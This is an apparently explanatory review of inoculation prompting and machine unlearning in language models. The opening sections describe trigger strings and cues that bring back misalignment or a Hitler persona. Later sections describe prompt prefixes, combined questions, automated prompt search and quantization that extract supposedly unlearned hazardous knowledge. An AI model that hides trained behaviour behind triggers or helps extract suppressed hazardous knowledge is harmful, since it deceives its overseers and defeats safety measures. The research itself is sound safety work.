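If inoculation works by tying a trait to its prompt, a similar prompt should bring the trait back. Experiments with deliberate triggers show that even a very general change in behavior can be tied to a prompt. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained an unusual string of characters and 6,000 examples of secure code whose prompts did not. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the string was present and behaved normally otherwise.

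Cues can also form by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

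Another experiment mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. When 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when a prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the Python prompt, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

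Training GPT-4.1 on a small set of questions and answers based on Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, made it give its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a certain format. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model then almost never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many answers. When the training used a different inoculation prompt, only wording very similar to that prompt brought the persona back.

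Later studies disagree about how common such cues are. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of the experiments, in which Qwen3-32B learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721. That matches the low rate Dubiński and colleagues reported for harmless cues in that model. By contrast, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used inoculation prompts that contained an invented word and found that every related cue raised misalignment.

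The question matters in practice because Anthropic uses inoculation when training its Claude models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, but they tested the models without the inoculation prompt. In the same research, safety training on conversations removed misalignment in conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model carried out tasks as an agent.

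### What keeps learning in its context

What a model learns seems more likely to depend on a cue when telling two situations apart helps the model fit the training data. In the recipe experiment, the presence of fish reliably distinguished the poisonous recipes from the others, so the model could fit all the data without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues' original data contained only insecure code, and nothing in it discouraged a general change. After training on it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time without any cue and 65% when the prompt resembled the coding tasks.

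Inoculation also tends to work better when the training prompt already elicits the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted trait before training, and how well it later inoculated against it. The two were correlated at 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the model did not follow the instructions at all before training, so its initial behaviour could not be used to predict which instructions would work.

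When Riché and Warncke rephrased the inoculation prompt from one example to the next instead of keeping it fixed, wanted traits carried over better to ordinary prompts, but unwanted traits often did too.

The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. With the prompt restored, the model gave misaligned replies to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers alone and 3.1% when the training text included reasoning, possibly with an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer.

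Once a model has learned such a link, it can be activated by other prompts that the model represents similarly to the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts which bring back more of the hidden behaviour produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. A negated instruction can also work as a cue, perhaps because it shares most of its words with the original instruction.

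Even so, the outcome is hard to predict from the data and the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained inoculated models that differed only in their random seed. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" never brought out the Hitler persona in some of these models, but did so 90% of the time in others. Avoiding a textual cue may reduce such surprises. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with an adapter that is present only during training, and reports substantially fewer unexpected triggers.

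## How do unlearning methods try to remove knowledge?

Fine-tuning on medical questions made a model stop answering trivia questions, even though its weights still held the answers. Most unlearning methods are also forms of fine-tuning, so they too may hide knowledge rather than remove it.

### What counts as success

Unlearning aims at a model like one trained without the forget set, but no single model fits that description. Training involves chance, because the weights start out random and the examples come in a random order, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probabilities. With $A$ for the training procedure, $U$ for the unlearning procedure, $D$ for the training data and $D_f$ for the forget set, unlearning is exact if

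$$U(A(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f).$$

The sign in the middle means that both sides produce any given set of weights with the same probability.

Nobody can tell whether a model has fully unlearned some of its training data just by examining its final weights. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training twice on the same data can produce different weights, and that a given set of weights could have come from more than one dataset. Any guarantee that the data's influence is gone therefore has to come from the unlearning procedure.

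The condition concerns data, and removing data does not always remove a fact. For example, if the forget set is the Harry Potter novels, a model retrained without them could still learn the name of Harry's school from an encyclopedia article in the retain set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, add that a request may name a fact or an ability that the model learned from unknown records. Then there is no definite forget set to leave out, so somebody has to decide what the unlearned model should resemble.

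### Exact unlearning with shards and checkpoints

Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining cheaper with SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Developers have to adopt it before they first train the model:

1. Split the data at random into separate parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on. Save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, before adding each slice.
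3. To classify something new, run all the models and take a majority vote.
4. To remove an example, return to the checkpoint from before its slice and repeat the later training without it.

Only one of the models ever processed the removed example, and the checkpoint predates it, so nothing of its influence remains.

In an invented case, ordinary training makes three passes over 100,000 examples and so processes 300,000. SISA divides them into 10 shards of 10,000, each with five slices of 2,000. A shard's model makes one pass over its first 2,000 examples, one over its first 4,000, and so on up to 10,000. That comes to 30,000 per shard, so the initial training costs the same as before. The cost of removing one example depends on where it is:

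| Slice that contains the example | Examples to process again |
|---|---|
| First | 30,000 |
| Second | 28,000 |
| Third | 24,000 |
| Fourth | 18,000 |
| Fifth | 10,000 |

The average is 22,000, about 7% of what full retraining requires. Most of the reduction comes from sharding. Slicing reduces the expected amount of retraining by at most a third, however many slices there are.

The saving disappears when many requests arrive together. If 30 requests fall in random shards, the expected share of the 10 shards that need retraining is

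$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA saved time as long as there were fewer than about three requests per shard.

With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA made retraining 4.63 times faster on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, retraining was only 1.36 times faster. The share of photographs with the correct label among the top five guesses fell by about 19 percentage points, because each model had too few examples of each kind. In another experiment, starting from a network already trained on public data made the accuracy loss much smaller, but SISA cannot remove anything the network learned from that data.

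A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, so that shortcut would not help much. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, add that SISA needs a lot of storage and a special training process that developers cannot add once a model is in use. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, developers would have to store 1,000 checkpoints and run 20 models for every answer. Random sharding would also put documents about a famous novel or a branch of biology into every shard, so removing the whole subject would mean retraining every model. Researchers still study the method for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

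### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Approximate methods start from the finished model and give up the guarantee. Most of them minimise a loss of the form

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}},$$

where the first term measures how much of the forget set the model still shows, the second measures how badly it does on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A low value does not establish that the model resembles a retrained one.

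Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. With $p$ for the probability that the model gives to a text, it minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \log p(\text{forget text}),$$

so every step changes the weights in the direction that makes the text less probable. In its basic form it has no retain term and needs only the forget set.

Gradient ascent steps backwards in the hope of undoing the original training. It starts from the fully trained weights, but each step of the original training depended on all the steps before it. Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent follows a new path through the space of possible weights and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

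A more immediate problem is that $\log p$ has no lower limit. Reducing a text's probability from 1 to one in a million lowers the loss from 0 to about −13.8, and by then the model has stopped producing the text for practical purposes. Yet reducing the probability further, to one in a trillion, lowers the loss by the same amount again, to about −27.6.

The strength of the push makes this worse. As in the explanation of inoculation prompting, the push at each position is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct token. Gradient ascent lowers $p$, so the push grows from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to nearly 1 and stays there. The model therefore changes fastest after it has stopped giving the answer, which damages other knowledge that depends on the same weights.

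Gradient ascent can cause what Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call catastrophic collapse. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, from a benchmark called TOFU, and then tried to make it forget some of them. When it had to forget two authors, the model came closest to one retrained without them at the sixth step of gradient ascent, then rapidly got worse. Models unlearned this way tend to repeat words or write gibberish. Stopping early can prevent that, but the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

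Producing gibberish also falls short of the formal goal, because a model never trained on the invented authors would still write fluently about them but get the facts wrong.

Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on retained text:

$$\log p(\text{forget text}) - \lambda \log p(\text{retain text}).$$

The method therefore also needs a retain set. The retain-set term discourages damage but cannot go below zero, while the forget-set term can fall without limit. The total can therefore keep falling even as the model gets worse on the retain set, and this method also collapsed in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. A variant keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's, much as the distillation method did for trivia during medical fine-tuning.

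### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues wanted a loss that would stop lowering a text's probability once the text had become improbable. They adapted direct preference optimization, a method developers use to make chatbots give answers people prefer. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against the original model.

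Negative preference optimization, or NPO, treats every text in the forget set as a rejected answer and has no preferred ones. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This approaches zero as $r$ does, so it cannot fall without limit. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

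$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier shrinks as the text becomes less probable:

| $r$ | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 1 | 0.18 |

The value of $r$ in the last row is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A 20-token answer reaches that value if each token becomes a little under a third as likely as before. A larger $\beta$ makes the multiplier shrink sooner as $r$ falls. With $\beta = 1$, it would already be 0.02 at $r = 0.01$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

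Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps. Under NPO the weights still drift, but the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 1,000 steps to a million makes the distance a thousand times larger under gradient ascent, but only doubles it under NPO.

NPO needs the forget set and the original model's probabilities, and it works much better with a retain set. When the task was to forget 20 of the 200 authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that came close to the retrained model while keeping the model useful. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong details.

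Increasing the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and the model's general performance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain set preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, which is roughly what a retrained model would look like. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 made forgetting worse again.

NPO can therefore fail by forgetting too little. It can also fail because it only lowers the probability of particular texts, which a model can do by suppressing the answer instead of removing the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues left testing with adversarial prompts to later work.

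### Misdirecting the model's internal activity

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the activity inside the network and affects the output only indirectly. At any layer, the network represents each token as a list of numbers, $h$. RMU picks one layer and a random direction $u$, a list of the same length, which stays fixed throughout. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_{\theta} - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_{\theta} - h_{0} \rVert^2,$$

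where $h_{\theta}$ is the activity in the model being trained, $h_0$ is the activity in an unchanged copy of the original, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the text. The first term pulls the activity on all forget text towards the single point $c\,u$, and the second holds the activity on retained text where it was. The constant $c$ sets how far away the target is, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes, developers tune the choice of layer and of which weights to update.

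*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the effect with questions about the jobs of a person's two parents. If the activity for both questions reaches the target, the later layers receive the same input each time, so the model has to respond to both in the same way, perhaps by naming the same job or by not answering.

RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a set of multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In an earlier version, called CUT, the researchers found a direction by running the model on "You are a novice at" followed by a topic, doing the same with "expert", and taking the difference in activity. They wanted to move the model towards a novice's level of knowledge. RMU uses a random direction and still works, which suggests that it disrupts the model's processing of a subject instead of returning the model to a beginner's state.

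The forget set for CUT consisted of biology papers and of passages collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers did not use the test questions for unlearning. They computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to apply CUT to a model with 34 billion parameters.

CUT used general Wikipedia articles as its retain set because they worked better than the harmless texts collected on related subjects, which retaught the model some of what it was supposed to forget. The retain set therefore gave little protection to the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous knowledge, so unlearning could damage it. Xu and colleagues likewise note that what RMU preserves depends on what the retain set covers.

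*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that RMU makes the model less confident about the next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. It also reports that RMU works less well when applied to middle and later layers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the size of the original activations instead of using a fixed distance.

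Other researchers object that RMU disturbs too much. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for treating all features of the activity alike when harmful and harmless knowledge overlap. *Forget What Comes Next* proposes removing only the statistical link between the activity and the next token. It proves that a small RMU loss guarantees that this link is weak. RMU therefore achieves this aim by collapsing everything to one point, but that also erases differences that could have stayed.

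### Training on replacement answers

Developers can also train a model to give a different answer. For each question in the forget set they choose a substitute and minimise

$$-\log p(\text{substitute} \mid \text{question}),$$

usually together with a retain loss. This is ordinary fine-tuning, so the loss cannot fall below zero and the push fades as the model learns the substitute. The cost is that somebody has to write or generate suitable substitutes.

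The easiest substitute answer is "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to give this answer also tended to give it to common-sense questions. Medical fine-tuning has a similar effect on trivia questions.

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), an early and influential attempt to remove a real subject from a language model, used more plausible substitutes. According to Lizzo and Heck, the researchers first trained a second model further on the material they wanted to remove. They then identified the words most closely tied to Harry Potter by finding those whose scores had risen most compared with the original model. They also replaced distinctive expressions with generic ones and used the results to produce an alternative label for every token. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model to predict these labels.

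*Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) reports that the training text totalled 3.1 million tokens and combined the novels with generated discussions and blog posts about them. After unlearning, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. It completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon", and wrote that Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball.

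Other researchers soon found that much of the knowledge was still there. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued in its subtitle that removal was "harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that, when asked in Russian who Harry Potter was, the model correctly answered that he was a fictional character from J. K. Rowling's novels. It identified Dumbledore too. Training on the alternative labels had changed the model's answers in English but had not stopped it from answering correctly in Russian.

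The answers were also inconsistent. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), one reply was that Rowling had not written the Harry Potter series, and another was that no such series existed. A model that had never been trained on text about the books might generate false details about them, but nothing in its training would lead it to deny that Rowling wrote them. The denial suggests that the model still associated her with the series.

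### Editing located facts

Editing methods rely on a fact having an identifiable place in the weights. They find that place and change little else. A simplified calculation for one layer shows how this can work. Let $W$ be the layer's weights and let $k$, a list of numbers of length 1, be the activity that represents Virginia Woolf. The layer turns $k$ into $Wk$, which later layers use to produce the titles of her books. To make it produce some other output $v$ instead, set

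$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,k^{\top}.$$

Now $W'k = v$, as intended. For any other input $q$, the output changes by $(v - Wk)$ times the overlap $k \cdot q$. The edit's precision therefore depends on how separately the model represents different subjects. If another author's activity has an overlap of 0.3 with Woolf's, the output for that author changes by 30% as much as the output for Woolf. If there is no overlap, it doesn't change.

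Such edits require access to the weights and a way to find where to make the change, but often little training text. People usually use them to replace an outdated fact with a new one. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for what remains of the old fact. Part of it may well remain, because a network can store the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately.

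PISCES, a recent method, removes whole concepts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers select the features that correspond to the concept and edit the matching directions in the weights. In tests on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, PISCES removed slightly more of the concept than competing methods and did less damage to other knowledge. It doesn't remove parts of the concept that the selected features fail to capture, and it doesn't change the network's attention weights, which carry information between positions in the text. It takes little compute only if the autoencoder has already been trained.

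Task vectors avoid the search for a location. Developers fine-tune a copy of the model on the material they want to remove, which gives weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and then move the original weights $\theta_0$ the opposite way:

$$\theta_u = \theta_0 - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0).$$

Subtracting a task requires only the forget set, but it can damage a similar one. Lizzo and Heck's method, UNLEARN, estimates which directions the two tasks share and leaves those out of the subtraction.

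Xu, Du and colleagues write in their March 2026 survey, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, that editing offers direct control when a target is well localised, but that entangled concepts make the target hard to locate. They add that a local edit can introduce its own safety risks when prompts differ from those its designers expected.

### Filters and instructions

Some developers leave the model's weights unchanged and control its inputs or outputs. The simplest guardrail is an instruction telling the model to behave as if it had never heard of a subject. A filter checks the question or the answer and substitutes a fixed reply if it detects the forbidden subject. Both are quick to set up and need little or no training data.

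*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives examples of Llama 2 replies that the study counted as correct unlearning. Given a passage about the device that let Hermione travel back in time, the model replied, "I'm afraid I've never heard of such a thing, Hermione". A reader might reasonably suspect that the model was acting.

In-context unlearning adds examples from the forget set to the prompt with altered answers, alongside retained examples with correct answers. In the classification experiments that Xu and colleagues review, this made the model less confident about the targeted examples without lowering its accuracy on others. The effect depends on the prompt's length and composition, and it lasts only while those examples are in the prompt.

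Another approach trains a small assistant model to memorize only the forget set, then subtracts the assistant's raw scores from the main model's. Suppose the main model gives a correct name a score of 6 and a generic alternative 4, while the assistant gives them 5 and 1. After subtraction the scores are 1 and 3, so the generic alternative now scores higher. On other subjects, the assistant should score all words about equally, so subtracting its scores should barely change the main model's word probabilities. Lizzo and Heck report that such methods preserve a model's other abilities well, but they require running at least one extra model for every answer.

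Guardrails cannot meet the formal goal, because the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the guardrails. Guardrails can also fail when users don't have the weights. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-Round Thinking*, tested filters that check the prompt before the model answers. Adding a simple prefix to the prompt increased leaks about fictitious people up to 1,150-fold. Combining several questions into one raised accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions from 24.9%, about what guessing would give, to as much as 67.0%.

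One system has the model rewrite the user's question and draft an answer, then judges the two together and has the model reconsider uncertain cases. In its developers' tests, this made the suppression harder to get around, but the model still has the knowledge.

### Which methods are current

By August 2026, NPO and RMU had become standard choices for changing a model's weights. Xu and colleagues use NPO as their main example of training on output probabilities and RMU as their main example of training on internal activity. They use PISCES to illustrate editing and in-context unlearning to illustrate control without changing weights. Gradient ascent is still used, mostly as a component of other losses and as a baseline.

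Which method looks best depends on what the comparison measures. Xu and colleagues describe tests on the invented authors in which a variant of NPO beat RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and general usefulness. RMU suppressed more of the memorised text but did more damage to the model's other abilities. Gradient difference did badly on privacy because the resulting model behaved so differently on the forget set from one that had never learned it. It moved ahead when privacy was left out of the score.

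Much of the newer work changes how developers apply these losses. ReGLU trains only a small adapter and steers its changes away from directions that the retain set uses. Other methods train the model to resist attempts to recover the knowledge. Researchers also increasingly study repeated requests, because a company that deletes personal data will keep receiving them. Each update can damage the model further or bring back something that an earlier one removed. O³ gives the removals their own adapters and uses a detector to decide when to switch them on. It needs no retain set and preserved general abilities better than the methods it was compared with, but its success depends on how well the detector recognises the forbidden subjects.

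## How can one tell removed knowledge from hidden knowledge?

Researchers mostly judge unlearning methods with a few standard benchmarks, which consist of questions about the forget set and the retain set. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. A good score on these benchmarks shows that a model has stopped giving certain answers. To find out whether the answers are still in its weights, a tester has to ask the questions in other ways, look inside the model or change the weights.

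### What the main benchmarks measure

The TOFU benchmark contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They can fine-tune a second copy of the original model on only the remaining authors, which shows what perfect unlearning would look like.

MUSE tests unlearning on real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, using six criteria. The unlearned model should not continue passages from the forget set word for word, answer questions about their content, or reveal that they were in its training data. It should still answer questions about the retain set. The method should also work with large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

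The privacy criterion uses membership inference, which means guessing from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. MUSE compares how well such guesses work on the unlearned model and on a model retrained without the forget set. The ideal difference is zero, because a text also stands out if the model gives it a much lower probability than text it was never trained on.

WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that test knowledge from pre-training. A successful unlearning method lowers accuracy on these questions to about 25%, the level of guessing, without lowering accuracy on ordinary exam questions.

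A score near chance can also come from a damaged model. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model that scored 26% on the biology questions after negative preference optimization (NPO). When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they asked it to answer in its own words, it wrote gibberish.

Benchmarks that score written answers by their overlap with the correct wording can also misjudge whether a model has forgotten a fact. A TOFU answer is a full sentence in which only a few words matter, so a reply with the wrong fact can still score highly. A model can also score low by rewording the sensitive answer, which makes the unlearning method appear to have worked. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls this "spurious unlearning". Many researchers now have another language model judge whether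 a reply gives the fact away.

### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence

Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the benchmarks, of a kind an ordinary user might make by accident. In TOFU, they joined a question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. A model retrained without data on the forgotten authors invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, did not flag the pair, and the model answered both correctly.

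Researchers replaced one wrong option in the ordinary exam questions that accompany WMDP with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the forget set. The original model did slightly better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity on the forget set, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points to nearly the level of guessing. Unlearning had made the model fragile, beyond the sensitivity to small changes in a test that language models often show.

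They also showed that benchmarks are easy to exploit. A filter that blocked any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name scored between 99.7% and 100% on TOFU without changing the model. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on the word "college", which appeared in an introductory phrase that the testing software placed before most of the harmless questions but not before the hazardous ones. Without that phrase, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

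The benchmarks' creators warned against relying on them too heavily. WMDP's creators wrote that using it alone may give "a false sense of model safety", yet Thaker and colleagues found several papers that relied on it alone. Shankar and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the main benchmarks detect suppression well but cannot certify that knowledge has been removed.

### Rephrased questions and implied facts

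A tester who can only send prompts can still vary the question. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 unlearning methods on rephrased questions, reversed relations and facts that follow in one step from a forgotten one, and found that unlearned models still recalled the answers to rephrased questions.

Changing the language can also reveal hidden knowledge. The model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter identified him in Russian. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which translating or paraphrasing questions brought back a large fraction of the suppressed facts.

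*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests whether a fact the model was made to unlearn can be inferred from others it still holds. Suppose a model has unlearned that Ana was born in Lisbon. If it still states that she and her brother were born in the same hospital, and that the hospital is in Lisbon, anyone can work out her birthplace. The study used language models to judge such inferences and found that standard tests often greatly overestimate how much knowledge an unlearning method removes.

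If a fact can still be inferred after unlearning, the unlearning has not necessarily failed, because removing data may not remove the fact. A model retrained without a sentence about Ana's birthplace would support the same inference.

### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks have the model choose the most probable token at every step. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that never appears in a benchmark may appear occasionally in use. If each reply has a 1% chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 128 replies reveals it is

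$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%.$$

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big],$$

where $S_j$, between 0 and 1, is how much reply $j$ reveals. They generate $n = 200$ replies to each question. If replies score either 0 or 1 and $c$ of them reveal the answer, the estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

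If exactly one of the 200 replies is revealing, the estimate for $k = 100$ is 0.5, because a random sample of 100 of them has a 50% chance of including it.

These are their results for a small Llama 3.2 model on TOFU, with no restriction on which tokens it could generate. A reply scores 1 if the correct answer follows from it.

| Model | 1 reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
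| Never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. That conclusion is less clear-cut because a model that never learned about the forgotten authors still answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts (second row of the table). Some answers are easy to guess. For example, the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 replies to a MUSE question about which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland.

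A fairer measure subtracts the guesses. If $O$, $U$ and $N$ are the scores of the original, unlearned and never-trained models, the share of the original's advantage that survives unlearning is

$$\frac{U - N}{O - N}.$$

With 128 replies, this figure is about 81% for gradient difference and 47% for NPO, so both models probably retained knowledge. It is slightly negative for BLUR-NPO, so this test provides no evidence that knowledge remained after BLUR-NPO.

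RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples replies from the model and trains it against the most revealing ones. Its near-zero score is a success if the aim is to keep the answers from appearing, but it is far below the score of a model that never learned them. RULE may have taught the model to avoid answering questions about these authors. Or it may have taught the model to avoid the correct answers in particular, which the model could do only if its weights still held those answers.

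Restricting the model to its most probable tokens kept leakage on TOFU almost constant, no matter how many replies the researchers sampled. A company could therefore make its chatbot leak less by changing this setting, without removing any knowledge from the weights.

Repeated sampling is harder to interpret on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

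### Searching for a revealing question

Rybak and colleagues automated the search for prompts that bring out forgotten answers. One language model writes variations on a question, the unlearned model replies, and the variations whose replies reveal the most become the starting point for the next round. The table shows the percentage of 400 TOFU questions for which the model revealed the answer:

| Unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 samples, no search | With search |
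|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

On 100 biology questions from WMDP, the search raised the success rate from 32% to 93% for a model trained to say "I don't know".

These figures probably overstate how much knowledge remains in the models. The model that writes the questions is given the correct answer, so it can include hints, and the main results do not include a never-trained model for comparison. The problem is worst for WMDP, where the search only has to find a wording that makes the model favour the right letter. The search might often succeed even on a model with no knowledge of biology.

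### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to a model's internals can look for a fact that the model never states. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, notes that a model may still give a forgotten answer a high probability even when it fails to produce it. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier, to read a fact from the activity in the network's layers. Wang and colleagues found that unlearned models still held the target facts in their intermediate layers.

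In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) applied their unlearning method to nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often each model named the subject it was meant to forget, and how much probability it gave to that name at the start of its answer. Six models never named the subject. In four of these, the probability measure was tiny, at most 0.066 on the researchers' scale, but it was 3.06 in a Llama model and 6.19 in a DeepSeek model.

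Mahmood and colleagues classify traces below 1 as true erasure and those above 1 as obfuscation, though they acknowledge that this is a heuristic. A large trace is good evidence that the model still associates the prompt with the name, but a small trace is weaker evidence of erasure because a different prompt might elicit the name.

Probes can also miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that probes find little in models unlearned with RMU, though carefully chosen prompts can still extract the knowledge. A probe reads only the activity that a particular prompt produces, and the weights may hold facts that this prompt does not activate.

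### Rounding the weights

Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantization, and in 2024 researchers discovered that it can undo unlearning. In the simplest version, each weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits used for each weight and the maximum is over a block of weights.

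Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200, and unlearning moves another weight from 30 to 33. With 4-bit quantization, the step $\Delta$ is 25, so both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is about 1.6, so they round to 29.7 and 32.8.

Unlearning tends to make small changes like this one, because developers use small training steps to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that unlearned models trained with a retain term kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantization to 8 bits made little difference. The table shows how closely models continued passages from the Harry Potter novels, with 100 for a perfect match:

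| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 12.4 | 70.9 |

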